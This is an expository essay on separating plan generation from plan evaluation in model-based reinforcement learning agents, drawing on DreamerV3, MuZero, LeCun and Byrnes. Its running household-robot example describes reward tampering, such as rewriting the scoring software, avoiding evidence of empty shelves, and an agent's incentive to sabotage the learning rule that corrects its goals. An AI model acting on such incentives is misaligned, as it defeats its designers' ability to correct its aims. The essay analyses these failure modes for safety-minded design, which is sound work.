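# Separating the Generation of Thoughts from Their Evaluation in Model-Based Agents

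## What the generator and the evaluator do, and how one can corrupt the other

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that acts and observes the results) learns from reward, a number that measures how well things are going. A model-based agent also learns to predict the results of its actions, and it uses those predictions to compare courses of action before taking any of them. Many such agents split decision-making between two components. A generator proposes thoughts, which can be beliefs or imagined scenes but are most often plans. An evaluator scores these thoughts, and the agent acts on whatever scores well. A weakness of this arrangement is that the generator can influence the evaluator.

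Besides the generator, a typical agent of this sort has a world-model, the learned part that predicts what the agent will observe and what its actions will cause. It has a reward function, a fixed rule or an outside source (a person with a button, say) that issues the reward. And it has a value function, a learned estimate of future reward, which in most designs does the evaluator's job. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the value of a situation $s$ as the expected sum of all later rewards, where a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

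$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots]$$

The generator proposes plans, the world-model predicts where each one leads, the value function scores each predicted result, and the agent carries out the best-scoring plan or just its first step. The agent then receives an observation and a reward, uses them to correct the world-model and the value function respectively, and repeats the process. Agents usually alternate between learning and planning, as Murphy notes, so a half-trained agent is already choosing which data it will learn from next.

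*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents DreamerV3, an agent that was run on more than 150 tasks. In training, DreamerV3 works roughly this way. It imagines 16 steps ahead, adds up the rewards that its world-model predicts, and uses a value function to estimate the rewards after that. It is an actor-critic agent. The actor chooses actions, so it is a kind of generator, and the critic is the value function.

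In the basic form of actor-critic learning, both parts learn from one quantity, called the surprise. It is the reward just received, plus the discounted value of the new situation, minus the value of the old one. Suppose the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9, the critic values both the old and new situations at 60, and the step brought a reward of 8. The surprise is $8 + 54 - 60 = 2$. The critic raises its estimate of the old situation by a fraction of the surprise, perhaps a tenth, from 60 to 60.2. Because the surprise was positive, the actor makes the action it just took a little more likely. Training therefore pushes the critic to make surprises small and the actor to find actions that make them positive.

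In each case, training changes a neural network's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, usually through a gradient update. The training program computes an error, works backwards through the network to find how a small increase in each parameter would affect that error, and nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers it. The update can change every parameter that contributed to the result. If the actor's training signal ran back into the critic, the update could easily lower the error by raising the critic's scores across the board, without changing the actor's behaviour. Hafner and colleagues put a stop-gradient, which keeps an error signal from changing the parameters behind it, around the term in the actor's training rule that contains the critic's estimate.

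### Why a learned estimate scores the plans

An agent acting in the world usually can't score plans directly with its reward function, because that function responds only to things that have already happened. It has to use a learned forecast instead. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes makes this restriction part of the definition of a model-based agent, which can't query the reward function about hypothetical cases and learns about it only by observing it in action. A chess program can score plans directly, since the rules determine who has won in any position it can simulate.

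Usually the delay does little harm. A bad plan earns a bad reward, the value function lowers its estimate, and the agent does better next time. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes points to plans for which this correction may come too late, such as copying the agent onto other computers or editing the reward function.

Byrnes gives a human example of a conflict between the reward function and the learned value function. Many people refuse a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. Taking it would produce a large reward, but their value function scores the plan as bad, and that score determines what they do. Some people also take naltrexone against opioids or disulfiram against alcohol, which amounts to editing the reward function to match the value function. This is sensible for the person, but if an agent did the same, a designer who was relying on the reward function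 to set its aims would lose the means of correcting them.

### A robot that keeps a pantry stocked

Suppose a household robot's only job is to keep a pantry of ten shelves stocked. Each evening it points its camera at the shelves, and its world-model classifies each shelf in view as full or empty. The reward function, a short fixed program, then gives the robot ten points minus one for each shelf classified as empty. Shelves outside the camera's view don't reduce the reward. This rule is easy to compute but flawed, because it rewards the robot for what it perceives rather than for the food the household cares about.

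Four shelves are empty this morning, including the flour shelf, and the generator proposes three plans. A plan's score is the value function's forecast of points per evening over the coming week. Its real worth is the number of shelves that will hold food on an average evening. The scoring error is the difference between the two.

| Plan | Score | Real worth | Scoring error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the usual shop and buy what is missing | 8 | 8 | 0 |
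| Order everything from a new wholesaler | 9 | 5 | +4 |
| Rewrite the scoring software so that every evening earns ten points | 10 | 4 | +6 |

The wholesaler delivers late. The third plan buys nothing, so the household gradually empties the six full shelves. Anyone in the household would pick the shop. A robot that picks the plan with the highest score rewrites its software, and if somebody blocks that plan, it orders from the wholesaler.

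The wholesaler plan is a scoring error. The value function was trained on punctual deliveries, and it scores an unfamiliar supplier as if it were just as punctual. Even without an attack, choosing the highest-scoring plan favours plans whose scores are too high, and the more plans the generator proposes, the more likely it is that the chosen plan is one of them.

Errors of this kind get very large in real agents. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, studied TD-MPC2, an agent that searches over short sequences of movements and uses a learned value function to estimate what follows the last one. They compared its estimates with what its learned policy (its rule for choosing actions without search) actually earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple simulated hopper, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 746% and 2159% too high on two tasks with a humanoid of 61 degrees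 of freedom. Searching further ahead reduces the damage because discounting shrinks the final estimate's share of the score. Estimates can also be too low. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2, after training without its planner, gave almost every episode the same score, well below the true value. Underestimates make the agent pass over good plans, but a search for high scores does not favor plans with such errors.

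Shared training corrupts the robot's beliefs rather than its plans. Suppose the designer lets reward update the whole robot, including the network that classifies the camera images. On evenings when that network mistakes the empty flour shelf for a full one, the reward is a point higher, and the update strengthens whatever produced the mistake. After enough evenings, the robot has learned to believe the shelves are full because that belief raises its reward, without any plan to deceive anyone. It may then see no reason to go shopping.

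The robot can end up misinformed even with an accurate image network if it controls where the camera points. It loses a point when it looks at the flour shelf but not when it looks elsewhere, so it learns to look elsewhere. Its beliefs then rest on selected evidence, meaning observations biased by its own choice of where to look. *Reward Function Design* describes a parallel case. An animal whose reward function penalises only a spider in view can see the spider, close its eyes and feel better, even though the spider is still there.

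Selection can bias an agent even when nothing rewards it for avoiding evidence, and Lin and colleagues attribute TD-MPC2's overestimates to this effect. The agent gathers data only where the planner takes it, so inflated estimates elsewhere stay uncorrected. They illustrate this with a small map that has two end points. Starting from the left, the planner always reaches the end with a reward of 10 and never visits the other end, whose estimated value is too high. Starting from the right, that uncorrected estimate leads it to the worse end. A simpler agent that always went to the highest estimate would have visited the overvalued end early and corrected the error. Planning can also improve estimates. *Dream-MPC* reports that TD-MPC2 underestimated values by much less when it trained with a planner that samples many random actions. I think these results are compatible, because a planner corrects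 estimates only for the places it visits.

Tampering means acting to change the evaluator, its inputs or its training signal, as the third plan does. That plan's score of ten assumes that the value function has learned to forecast the reward reading. If it has instead learned to forecast food, and gives high scores to flour and rice, it would score the rewriting plan at about four, and the robot would go to the shop. Byrnes gives a reason to think this can happen. Once the idea of full shelves predicts the reward accurately, there is no surprise left to shift credit from the shelves to the signal. Byrnes still considers it an open question whether a robot would try to seize its own reward button.

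### What independence could mean

An obvious response to these problems is to make the evaluator independent of the generator, but "independent" can refer to several properties, and a design can have one without the others.

The most literal form of separation gives the actor and the critic their own parameters. The two often share part of a network. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) note that earlier researchers blamed this sharing for interference between the two parts' gradient updates. They tested separate networks by training agents on Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, and measuring what information each network's representation carried. Compared with a shared network, the actor's representation carried 20% less information about which training level the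 agent was in, and the critic's carried 35% more. The actor's also carried 23% more information about the action the agent had just taken, while the critic's carried 48% less. Although the two networks specialised, the critic still biased the actor's updates, and through them the data that the agent collected. Some changes that improved the critic's predictions even risked keeping the agent from the best policy.

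Two networks that share no parameters can also learn from the same signal, as the actor and the critic do when both learn from the surprise. In the pantry, separate training signals would mean that the image network learns only from what the camera records and that only the value function learns from reward. The two would still be connected through the data. DreamerV3's critic learns mostly from trajectories that the world model and the actor imagine. Hafner and colleagues give these a weight of 1 in the critic's training, against 0.3 for recorded trajectories. A mistake in the world model can therefore pass into the critic.

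How reliably the evaluator catches the generator's bad plans depends on whether their errors are correlated. Suppose the generator presents a bad plan as good one time in ten, and the evaluator misses a bad plan at the same rate. A bad plan then gets through one time in a hundred if their errors are independent, but one time in ten if the errors come from the same blind spot. The robot's world-model and value function learned about deliveries from the same punctual suppliers, so both miss the problem with the wholesaler, and using separate networks would not have helped.

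Even if a householder checks the shelves in person and makes different mistakes from the robot's, the robot still has an incentive to interfere, since it could gain by locking the pantry door. Byrnes describes a model-based agent as having desires plus a "little demon", the learning rule, that keeps editing those desires to match the reward. An agent that understood this would by default have reason to sabotage the demon, since an edited successor would pursue different things, although it might instead come to value the demon's work. Demski and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) raise a similar worry in *Subsystem Alignment*. They describe one subsystem that forms beliefs and another that uses those beliefs to track its own success. The second may try to fool the first if it becomes the more capable. They grant that it isn't very realistic to treat subsystems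 as separate agents with goals. However, the problem can arise in the pantry robot without that assumption, as long as its value function gives the rewriting plan a ten.

Completely isolating the evaluator from the generator would remove the generator's influence, but it would also make the evaluator useless. An evaluator needs information about the plans it scores; without it, the robot might as well choose at random. That information comes from the generator. The value function can't inspect next Tuesday's delivery, only the world-model's prediction of it, and that prediction can be wrong in a way that makes the plan look better than it is. Byrnes notes that the brainstem has its own senses, separate from those of the cortex. Similarly, an evaluator with a second camera could check claims about what is in the pantry today, but not claims about next Tuesday.

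The scores also have to go back to the generator, or they couldn't affect what the robot does. Each one carries a little information about how the evaluator scores plans, including its mistakes, and a generator that learns from thousands of scores can come to produce plans that fit those mistakes. The evaluator gets most of its corrections from plans the robot has carried out, which are mainly the ones it scored highly.

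## Brain-inspired designs in which one part proposes and another judges

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety, thinks the human brain is an agent of this kind. In his account, the generator is learned almost entirely during life, while the rules for judging thoughts good or bad are mostly innate. A designer who wants a fixed evaluator to govern a learned generator needs much the same arrangement. Byrnes presents this account as his current view, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. According to a sympathetic essay in Asterisk, neuroscience gives it some support, but its details are far from validated.

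### Byrnes's cycle

The Thought Generator, which is roughly the cortex, produces a thought. Byrnes uses "thought" to mean whatever the cortex is doing at that moment, including planning to eat candy or half-noticing a sight. Sensory input and the world-model rule out most thoughts. For example, someone at a desk in Boston can imagine diving off Madagascar but can't think that they are doing it now. Reinforcement learning influences which of the many remaining thoughts occurs. The Thought Generator therefore combines the actor and the world-model, which are separate in DreamerV3.

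The Thought Assessors then turn the thought into a scorecard. Byrnes thinks there are hundreds or thousands of them, each a small learned circuit that predicts one signal from the Steering Subsystem (mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem). One might predict goosebumps and another tears. One predicts valence, the overall signal that the current thought is good or bad. An Assessor can base its prediction on any activity in the Thought Generator, including activity that causes no movement. In Byrnes's example, once an Assessor has learned that the idea of kittens shivering in cold rain tends to come before crying, a person can bring on tears just by imagining the kittens. The Thought Generator can thus affect the Assessors without any outward action.

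The Steering Subsystem combines the scorecard with information of its own, such as pain and hunger, and sets the thought's actual valence, either keeping the Assessor's estimate or replacing it. It may also release hormones or trigger reflexes, but valence is the important output here. A thought with strongly positive valence persists, and can start to control behaviour and bring up further thoughts. If the valence is strongly negative, the thought disappears and the Thought Generator produces another.

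Both learned parts then update. Each Assessor learns from the Steering Subsystem's actual signals, which are what it should have predicted. The Thought Generator learns to produce thoughts with higher valence, and its world-model separately learns from errors in its predictions of sensory input. An Assessor predicts only a fraction of a second ahead. But when the verdict repeats the valence guess, each guess becomes the target for the one before it, so the Assessor can gradually learn to give the decision to cook a higher valence because it leads to dinner.

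### Why the innate circuits need a scorecard

If the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, no innate circuit can be wired in advance to the neurons that will represent "wholesaler". The Asterisk essay describes a scientist who makes a mistake in front of an admired colleague and feels ashamed. The shame comes largely from innate circuitry, which contains no representation of a scientist. The scorecard solves this problem by translating any thought into a fixed format. Its entry for tears means the same thing whichever concept raised it, so an innate rule can use that entry without any information about the concept.

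This translation discards most of the thought. Suppose the pantry robot considers buying flour and then taking the neighbour's. If every Assessor predicts the same for both thoughts, their scorecards match, and the fixed rule has to treat them alike.

How much a brain needs the scorecard depends on whether the cortex learns from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that supporters of the learning-from-scratch view probably include computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly. He expects most evolutionary psychologists to reject it, including Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think evolution supplied the mind with specialised modules. If they are right, innate circuits could connect directly to some of those modules, and the brain would need the scorecard less.

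Some evidence fits Byrnes's picture but doesn't test the scorecard itself. The Asterisk essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this variety if those regions contain many special-purpose rules. Fruit flies have something closer to a set of Assessors, with about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons that send signals to different compartments of a centre for associative learning.

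### A pantry thought goes through the cycle

Suppose the pantry robot has a brain like this, with three Assessors. Four shelves are empty and the battery is at 30%. The Steering Subsystem starts from the valence guess (between −10 and +10), subtracts 8 if the predicted battery use exceeds the charge shown on its gauge, and subtracts 5 if the predicted chance of a fall exceeds 10%. These numbers are invented.

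| | Walk to the shop now | Charge first, then walk to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Valence guess | +6 | +5 |
| Predicted battery use in the next hour | 50% | 0% |
| Predicted chance of a fall in the next hour | 4% | 1% |
| Verdict | −2 | +5 |

The Thought Generator first proposes walking to the shop now. The predicted 50% exceeds the 30% on the gauge, so the verdict is $6 - 8 = -2$, and the thought disappears. The next thought, to charge first, gets +5 and persists, so the robot goes to its charger.

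The valence Assessor predicted +6 for the first thought, but the verdict was −2, an error of −8. If it corrects a tenth of each error, its next prediction in the same situation will be 5.2. When the robot later walks to the shop and uses 40% of the battery, the battery Assessor lowers its forecast for such trips from 50% to 49%. The Thought Generator becomes a little more likely to propose charging when the battery is low.

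The fixed rule kept the robot from getting stranded, even though it contains nothing about shops or flour. But this depended on an accurate forecast. If the battery Assessor had predicted 20%, the walk would have received +6, and the robot would have stopped halfway.

The rule does not block the plan to rewrite the scoring software. That plan uses little battery and carries no risk of a fall, so the rule lets a high valence guess stand. Byrnes describes a human equivalent, in which someone thinks of surgically altering their own Steering Subsystem and its innate rules allow the idea.

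Byrnes compares the Learning Subsystem, his name for all the parts that learn, and the Steering Subsystem to two interlocking gears in a single machine. He warns against concluding that the first has outwitted the second, because the Learning Subsystem can't sustain a thought unless the Steering Subsystem endorses it, and the Steering Subsystem doesn't understand the world or have plans to thwart. In his view, a hunger striker's wish for freedom and wish for food both come from innate drives, so he also rejects the popular idea that the learned part holds a person's real values while the innate part produces base urges. A reviewer who finds that the robot approved a bad plan should therefore look for the rule or scorecard entry that let it through, and needn't suppose that one part rebelled against another.

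### One thought at a time

In the example, the robot never had both plans in mind at once. Byrnes thinks brains also consider one plan at a time, because a thought is a pattern of activity across much of the cortex. The thoughts of going to the café and going to the gym are different patterns in the same neurons, so a person has to think of one and then the other. Fragments of thoughts can still compete within small patches of cortex, and Byrnes accepts that this competition helps determine which thought forms.

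He illustrates the process with an imaginary fish swimming left towards its cave when it reaches a fork. The thought of turning right to a reef replaces the first thought for perhaps a quarter of a second. If the new thought is judged worse, the thought of the cave returns and the fish keeps going left with barely a twitch. Something similar seems to happen in rats. Johnson and Redish (2007) recorded neurons in the hippocampus while rats paused at a fork in a maze, and found activity representing one route followed by activity representing the other.

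Herd, Krueger and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mechanisms of Human Decision-Making*, cite similar evidence from monkeys. Rich and Wallis (2016) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two options. They trained a decoder to recognise the activity associated with each option. The two signals alternated, with one weak when the other was strong. Herd and colleagues expect people to compare options one by one mainly in new and difficult decisions, and think well-practised choices probably involve comparing them in parallel.

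An agent that considers thoughts one at a time can stop at the first good one. This saves time and gives it fewer chances to come across a plan with an inflated score, but it misses any better plan it hasn't generated.

### A good proposer can weaken the judge

Herd and colleagues built their theory into a simulated neural network with four parts. A proposer suggests one plan, and a predictor forecasts the plan's outcome and how valuable that outcome would be. An actor, corresponding to the brain's basal ganglia, accepts or rejects the plan based only on the predicted value. (DreamerV3's actor, in contrast, proposes actions.) If the actor rejects the plan, the units behind it become less active and another plan emerges, up to a limit of five. After the network carries out a plan, a critic computes the surprise, which trains the proposer and the actor, while the predictor learns from the actual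 outcome.

The network had to choose among five plans in ten situations, with one of four goals each time. In each run, the researchers withheld four of the 40 combinations of situation and goal for testing. The trained network chose a correct plan 95.9% of the time on familiar combinations but 47.7% of the time on withheld ones. When the researchers replaced the proposer with random draws, success on the withheld combinations rose to 92.0%.

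The proposer's first suggestion was right on 74.2% of the training trials, so the actor learned a bias towards accepting it. On the withheld combinations the first suggestion was right only 22.4% of the time, yet the actor still tended to accept it. Herd and colleagues offer this as an explanation of how habits form. It also shows that a generator can weaken an evaluator by being right so often that the evaluator gets little practice at rejecting suggestions, even if the generator never deceives it or directly changes its parameters. A builder could guard against this by continuing to mix random or deliberately bad plans into the evaluator's training.

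The predictor's judgments also depended heavily on its training. In a version of the task with occasional large punishments, Herd and colleagues trained the actor on an even mix of good and bad plans, but trained one predictor on mostly good plans and another on mostly bad ones. The network whose predictor was trained on mostly good plans chose a bad plan 46.6% of the time, compared with 7.9% for the other network.

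### Fixed costs and learned forecasts

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an agent that also combines innate drives with learned forecasts. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, has it minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. The cost of a state $s$ is

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The terms $\mathrm{IC}_i$ make up the intrinsic cost, a set of hard-wired drives such as avoiding damage or a flat battery. The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ make up a trainable critic, which forecasts the intrinsic cost of later states. To train the critic, the agent retrieves from memory an earlier state and the intrinsic cost that followed, then adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the forecast and that cost. The agent can have imagined these states, so the world model's errors can affect the critic,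 as in DreamerV3.

LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, since otherwise the agent could drift towards bad behaviour. But a module called the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task, and a drive with a weight near zero has almost no influence, however securely its formula is protected. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) lists how to build and train the configurator among the open problems, along with exactly how to train the critic. To keep the drives effective, a builder would need to limit the weights as well.

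LeCun's agent can apply its intrinsic cost to imagined states. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) presents this as a difference from reinforcement learning, since the agent knows its cost function and doesn't have to act to learn a state's cost. Byrnes's definition of a model-based agent excludes this kind of query. If the pantry robot could make such queries, it could apply a fixed rule to its world-model's prediction of next Tuesday's shelves.

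Some drives would also run into the problem that the scorecard addresses. LeCun suggests that an agent could innately like joy in the people around it. A battery gauge gives a fixed formula a number, but joy would appear somewhere in the agent's learned representation, and the formula would need a way to find it. LeCun's critic forecasts future costs, which doesn't solve this problem.

In LeCun's design, the actor gets more information from the evaluator than Byrnes's Thought Generator does. The actor can trace the cost back through the world-model and compute which small change to each action would lower it, while the Thought Generator gets only an evaluation of the thought as a whole. This lets the actor find low-cost plans efficiently, including plans whose cost is low because of a mistake in the critic. LeCun would also use the same signal to train perception and the world-model.

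Like Byrnes, LeCun expects complex thought to be sequential. His agent has a single world-model engine, so it can work on only one complex task at a time. It can later train a simple policy to copy its plans, and then act without deliberating.

### A working agent that trains everything together

Unlike LeCun's design, which is a proposal, and the network of Herd and colleagues, which had only 975 units, MuZero is a full-scale agent that plays games very well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, did not give it rules for what each move would do. MuZero turns the board or screen into a hidden state, a list of numbers, and learns to predict how each move would change that state and what reward the move would bring. It also predicts a policy and a value from each hidden state.

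Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search that simulates possible continuations, 800 in board games and 50 in Atari games. The policy steers the search towards promising moves, and the search rates each branch using the predicted rewards and values. MuZero usually plays the move that the search visited most. The policy then learns to match the search's choices, and the reward prediction learns from the rewards received. The value prediction learns from the final result in board games, and from several steps of reward plus a later value estimate in Atari.

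One training rule covers all of this. For each of $K$ imagined steps ($K$ was 5), it adds up the errors in reward, value and policy:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(\ell^{r}_k + \ell^{v}_k + \ell^{p}_k\right) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The last term discourages large parameters. Every update can change the generator, the evaluator and the world-model together, but separate targets help protect the evaluator from corruption, as separate networks might in other designs. MuZero gains nothing by raising its values across the board, because $\ell^{v}$ measures how far they are from their targets, and much of the content of those targets comes from real games.

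Joint training also affects the hidden state that the evaluator reads. This state only has to support good predictions of reward, value and policy, so it need not match the real board or contain enough information to redraw it. A pantry robot trained this way might not represent flour at all if flour made no difference to its points, and a person inspecting its plans would have trouble telling what they were about.

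MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go, even though AlphaZero, an earlier program, had been given the rules. It also set a new record for average performance across 57 Atari games. After training, it still played Atari well when it followed its policy without any real search, so the generator had learned much from the search. In all these experiments, the score came from a game that MuZero could not alter. The pantry robot's points come from its own camera and software, so MuZero's success doesn't show that joint training would be safe there.

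In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes uses MuZero to argue that motives have to come from somewhere. If MuZero's reward were always zero, he writes, it would make random moves forever and never start fighting for justice.

| Design | What proposes | What judges | What is fixed | What learns | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's account of the brain | Thought Generator | Thought Assessors and Steering Subsystem | Most of the Steering Subsystem | Thought Generator and Thought Assessors | Assessors: activity in the Thought Generator. Steering Subsystem: the scorecard and its own senses |
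| Herd and colleagues | Proposer | Actor before the plan, critic after it | Reward from the task and the layout of the four parts | All four parts | Actor: predicted value. Critic: the accepted plan and the reward |
| LeCun | Actor | Intrinsic cost and critic | Intrinsic cost, though not its weights | Critic, world-model, perception and policy | The perceived or predicted state |
| MuZero | Policy and tree search | Predicted rewards and value | Reward from the game and the search procedure | Policy, value, reward prediction and world-model, all together | A hidden state that need not match the real board |

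### Does the brain keep its actor and critic apart?

Much of the evidence that the actor and critic occupy separate brain areas comes from the striatum, the main input structure of the basal ganglia. Its lower (ventral) part responds to unexpected rewards whether or not the subject had to act to earn them, while its upper (dorsal) part responds mainly when the subject has to choose an action. This suggests that the ventral part is the critic and the dorsal part is the actor. *Integrating cortico-limbic-basal ganglia architectures for learning model-based and model-free navigation strategies* adds evidence from recordings and lesions that the ventral part has an evaluative role.

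Other researchers place the boundary between actor and critic elsewhere. *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia* places the critic in small patches scattered through the striatum, whose neurons inhibit dopamine cells, and the actor in the surrounding matrix. Koszeghy and Passecker (2026), in *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, likewise connect the patches with evaluation, but they think the ventral striatum selects a goal and keeps the animal engaged with it, which is not really a critic's role.

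*Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain* (Colas, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) tested the split in 39 people. A critic learns the value of a situation whatever the person does there, while some other learning methods estimate the value of each action directly. The two values usually rise and fall together, so they are hard to tell apart in a brain scan. The researchers therefore designed a game in which participants chose an action on some trials and only watched on others. Both kinds of trial led to the same pictures, which had different chances of paying money.

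High-resolution brain scans showed signals for errors in predicting the value of situations in the substantia nigra, a source of dopamine, as the actor-critic theory predicts. But these signals also appeared in the ventral and dorsal striatum, and signals for errors in predicting the value of actions appeared throughout the striatum. The model that best fitted people's choices combined an actor and critic with direct learning of action values. So the brain seems to compute what a critic computes, but the computation isn't confined to one part of the striatum.

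Recordings from single neurons make the division between actor and critic even less clear. In *Role of the primate ventral striatum as a neural hub*, Nejime, Yun and colleagues (2026) showed monkeys an object worth between 0.12 and 0.42 ml of a drink. A monkey could release a button to take it, or keep the button pressed and get whatever the next object was worth. This is close to the accept-or-reject decision that Herd and colleagues assign to their actor. In two of the monkeys, the researchers recorded 125 neurons in the ventral striatum, the supposed critic. At some point while the object was in view, 42 of them mainly reflected its value, 56 mainly reflected the monkey's choice, and 81 were in between. These groups overlap because some neurons moved from one to another. Activity tended to reflect value first and choice later. Stimulating the region electrically changed what the monkeys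 chose, as did boosting its dopamine input with light, so the region helps make the decision as well as value the object.

These findings count against assigning the actor and critic to separate regions, but they don't directly undermine Byrnes's main division, between learned and innate circuits, because he counts the whole striatum as learned. They are harder to reconcile with his claim that the Thought Assessors are in the striatum and only make predictions. He could reply that an Assessor's activity should change when the monkey starts thinking of releasing the button, because the Assessor then has a new thought to score. The location of the innate part is also disputed. LeCun compares his intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a small structure involved in emotion, while Byrnes counts the amygdala among the parts that learn.

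## Training the world-model and the evaluator on different signals

Even if the brain's actor and critic share the striatum, its parts could learn from different signals. Abram Demski argues that a learning agent seems to need separate signals. In *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019), he describes an "instrumental" part, which learns to act, and an "incorruptible" epistemic part, which learns only to predict. The generator belongs to the instrumental part and the world-model to the epistemic part. The value function also belongs to the epistemic part because, although it learns from reward, it only learns to predict it.

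Demski's argument starts from credit assignment, the problem of turning feedback into improvements. If the pantry robot predicts a full flour shelf and finds it empty, the observation shows which forecast was wrong and which way to correct it. Actions are harder to correct. If the robot loses two points on Thursday, the cause might be Monday's choice of shop or Tuesday's shopping list, and the robot never finds out what another shop would have delivered. Actor-critic learning handles this by judging each action by how the forecast of value changes, so the actor's training must not be able to inflate the forecast.

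Similarly, in the classifier systems that John Holland began to develop in the 1970s, small rules passed credit to each other for useful work, and some accumulated a lot of credit by activating productive rules without contributing anything themselves.

An agent can learn to act without a separate forecaster. Policy-gradient methods credit a reward to every action that came before it, and over many trials the useful actions accumulate more credit than the others. Demski thinks this makes learning much noisier and works only if the agent keeps returning to the same situations.

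### Ned, the spider and the songbird

Byrnes (2021), in *Reward Is Not Enough*, imagines a man, Ned, whose whole brain learns from a single rule. Whenever something bad happens, the rule changes the connections in his brain in whatever ways would make it less likely next time. Ned goes camping in the outback, wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running towards him. Afterwards he finds camping there less appealing, which is the rule's intended effect. He also becomes less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. The rule makes all three changes because each makes the bad signal rarer.

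According to Byrnes, brains avoid this by keeping the main reward signal away from much of their processing. Early sensory areas seem to learn purely by prediction, and the regions that help calculate reward seem to have their own training signals.

In Byrnes's other example, two parts both learn from reward but need opposite rewards. A young bird has to learn to sing, and an innate circuit judges how good each attempt sounds. Suppose the song rates 3 out of 10 and foraging is worth 5 (the numbers are invented). If the reward equals the song's quality, practice earns 3, so the bird forages instead and never improves. If the reward is 10 minus the quality, practice earns 7, but the bird does best by singing badly. Rewarding improvement fails too, because slow learners need the most practice but would earn almost nothing for it.

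Using two signals solves the problem. The area that controls the voice gets the song's quality as its reward, and the area that chooses between practice and foraging gets 10 minus the quality. The bird practises until its song rates more than 5, then looks for food. Byrnes says that evolution produced this solution, citing Fee and Goldberg (2011), although they presented their account of song learning as a hypothesis.

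### How a score can change a belief

A few lines of algebra reproduce Ned's failure to recognise spiders. Let $\theta$ be one parameter of the robot's world-model, and let $b$ be the robot's belief, as a probability, that the flour shelf is full. The value function multiplies this belief by $w$, the worth of a full shelf:

$$b = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad V = wb, \qquad \frac{dV}{d\theta} = w\,b(1-b)$$

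When $\theta = -2$ and $w = 10$, the belief is 0.12, the score is 1.19 and the gradient is 1.05. One training step up the gradient, with a step size of 0.5, raises $\theta$ to $-1.48$, the belief to 0.19 and the score to 1.86, although the robot has received no new evidence. Three such steps take the belief to 0.59, and five take it to 0.91.

To see what evidence would have done, suppose the robot reaches into the shelf. Let $y$ be 1 if its gripper touches a packet and 0 if it doesn't. A standard measure of prediction error is

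$$L = -y\ln b - (1-y)\ln(1-b), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\theta} = b - y$$

Training lowers this error. A step of the same size reduces the belief from 0.119 to 0.113 if the gripper finds nothing, and raises it to 0.17 if the gripper touches a packet. So the step that merely raised the score changed the belief more than touching flour would have.

Adding prediction error to the training isn't enough if the score can still change $\theta$. Suppose the shelf is empty every evening and each update tries to increase $V - L$. The two influences cancel when $w\,b(1-b) = b$, which gives

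$$b = 1 - \frac{1}{w}$$

With $w = 10$, the robot finds an empty shelf every night but remains 90% sure that it is full. With $w = 100$, it would be 99% sure. Its belief fully matches the evidence only when $w$ is 1 or less. The distortion is therefore worst for the things that matter most to the robot.

A stop-gradient between the belief and the score fixes this. The value function still receives 0.12 and computes a score of 1.19, but the training program treats $b$ as a constant, so the derivative of $V$ with respect to $\theta$ is zero. Only $L$ now trains $\theta$, while reward can still train $w$. The robot can still raise its score by buying flour, because the gripper will then find a packet and that evidence will raise the belief. It may also be able to raise its score by choosing what to observe, which a stop-gradient doesn't prevent.

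The derivation assumes that training pushes the score up. Fitting values to targets, as MuZero does, avoids this upward push only if the agent's beliefs can't change the reward. In the pantry example, a false belief raises both the target and the forecast, so the two can match perfectly even though the shelf stays empty.

### What the barrier costs

Demski finds his own conclusion unsatisfying. An agent should spend its limited computing power on predicting things that matter, but the barrier seems to keep practical concerns out of its beliefs altogether. He also finds it odd for one agent to pursue both utility and accuracy. If being an agent requires this structure, an agent might free itself from the constraint and so stop being one.

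The computing problem has a partial solution. If the flour shelf is full on a fraction $p$ of evenings, and the error in the world-model's prediction $b$ is multiplied by an importance weight $k$, the average gradient is $k(b - p)$, which is zero at $b = p$ for any positive $k$. Reward can therefore influence how much of the world-model's training goes to flour rather than wallpaper, without changing what it learns to predict about flour. The weight has to be the same for full and empty shelves, since a weight of zero on empty shelves would leave the robot's optimism uncorrected. Byrnes thinks some higher visual areas in the brain have a similar signal, which rewards them for finding important things whether good or bad. A network with limited capacity would still become less accurate about wallpaper.

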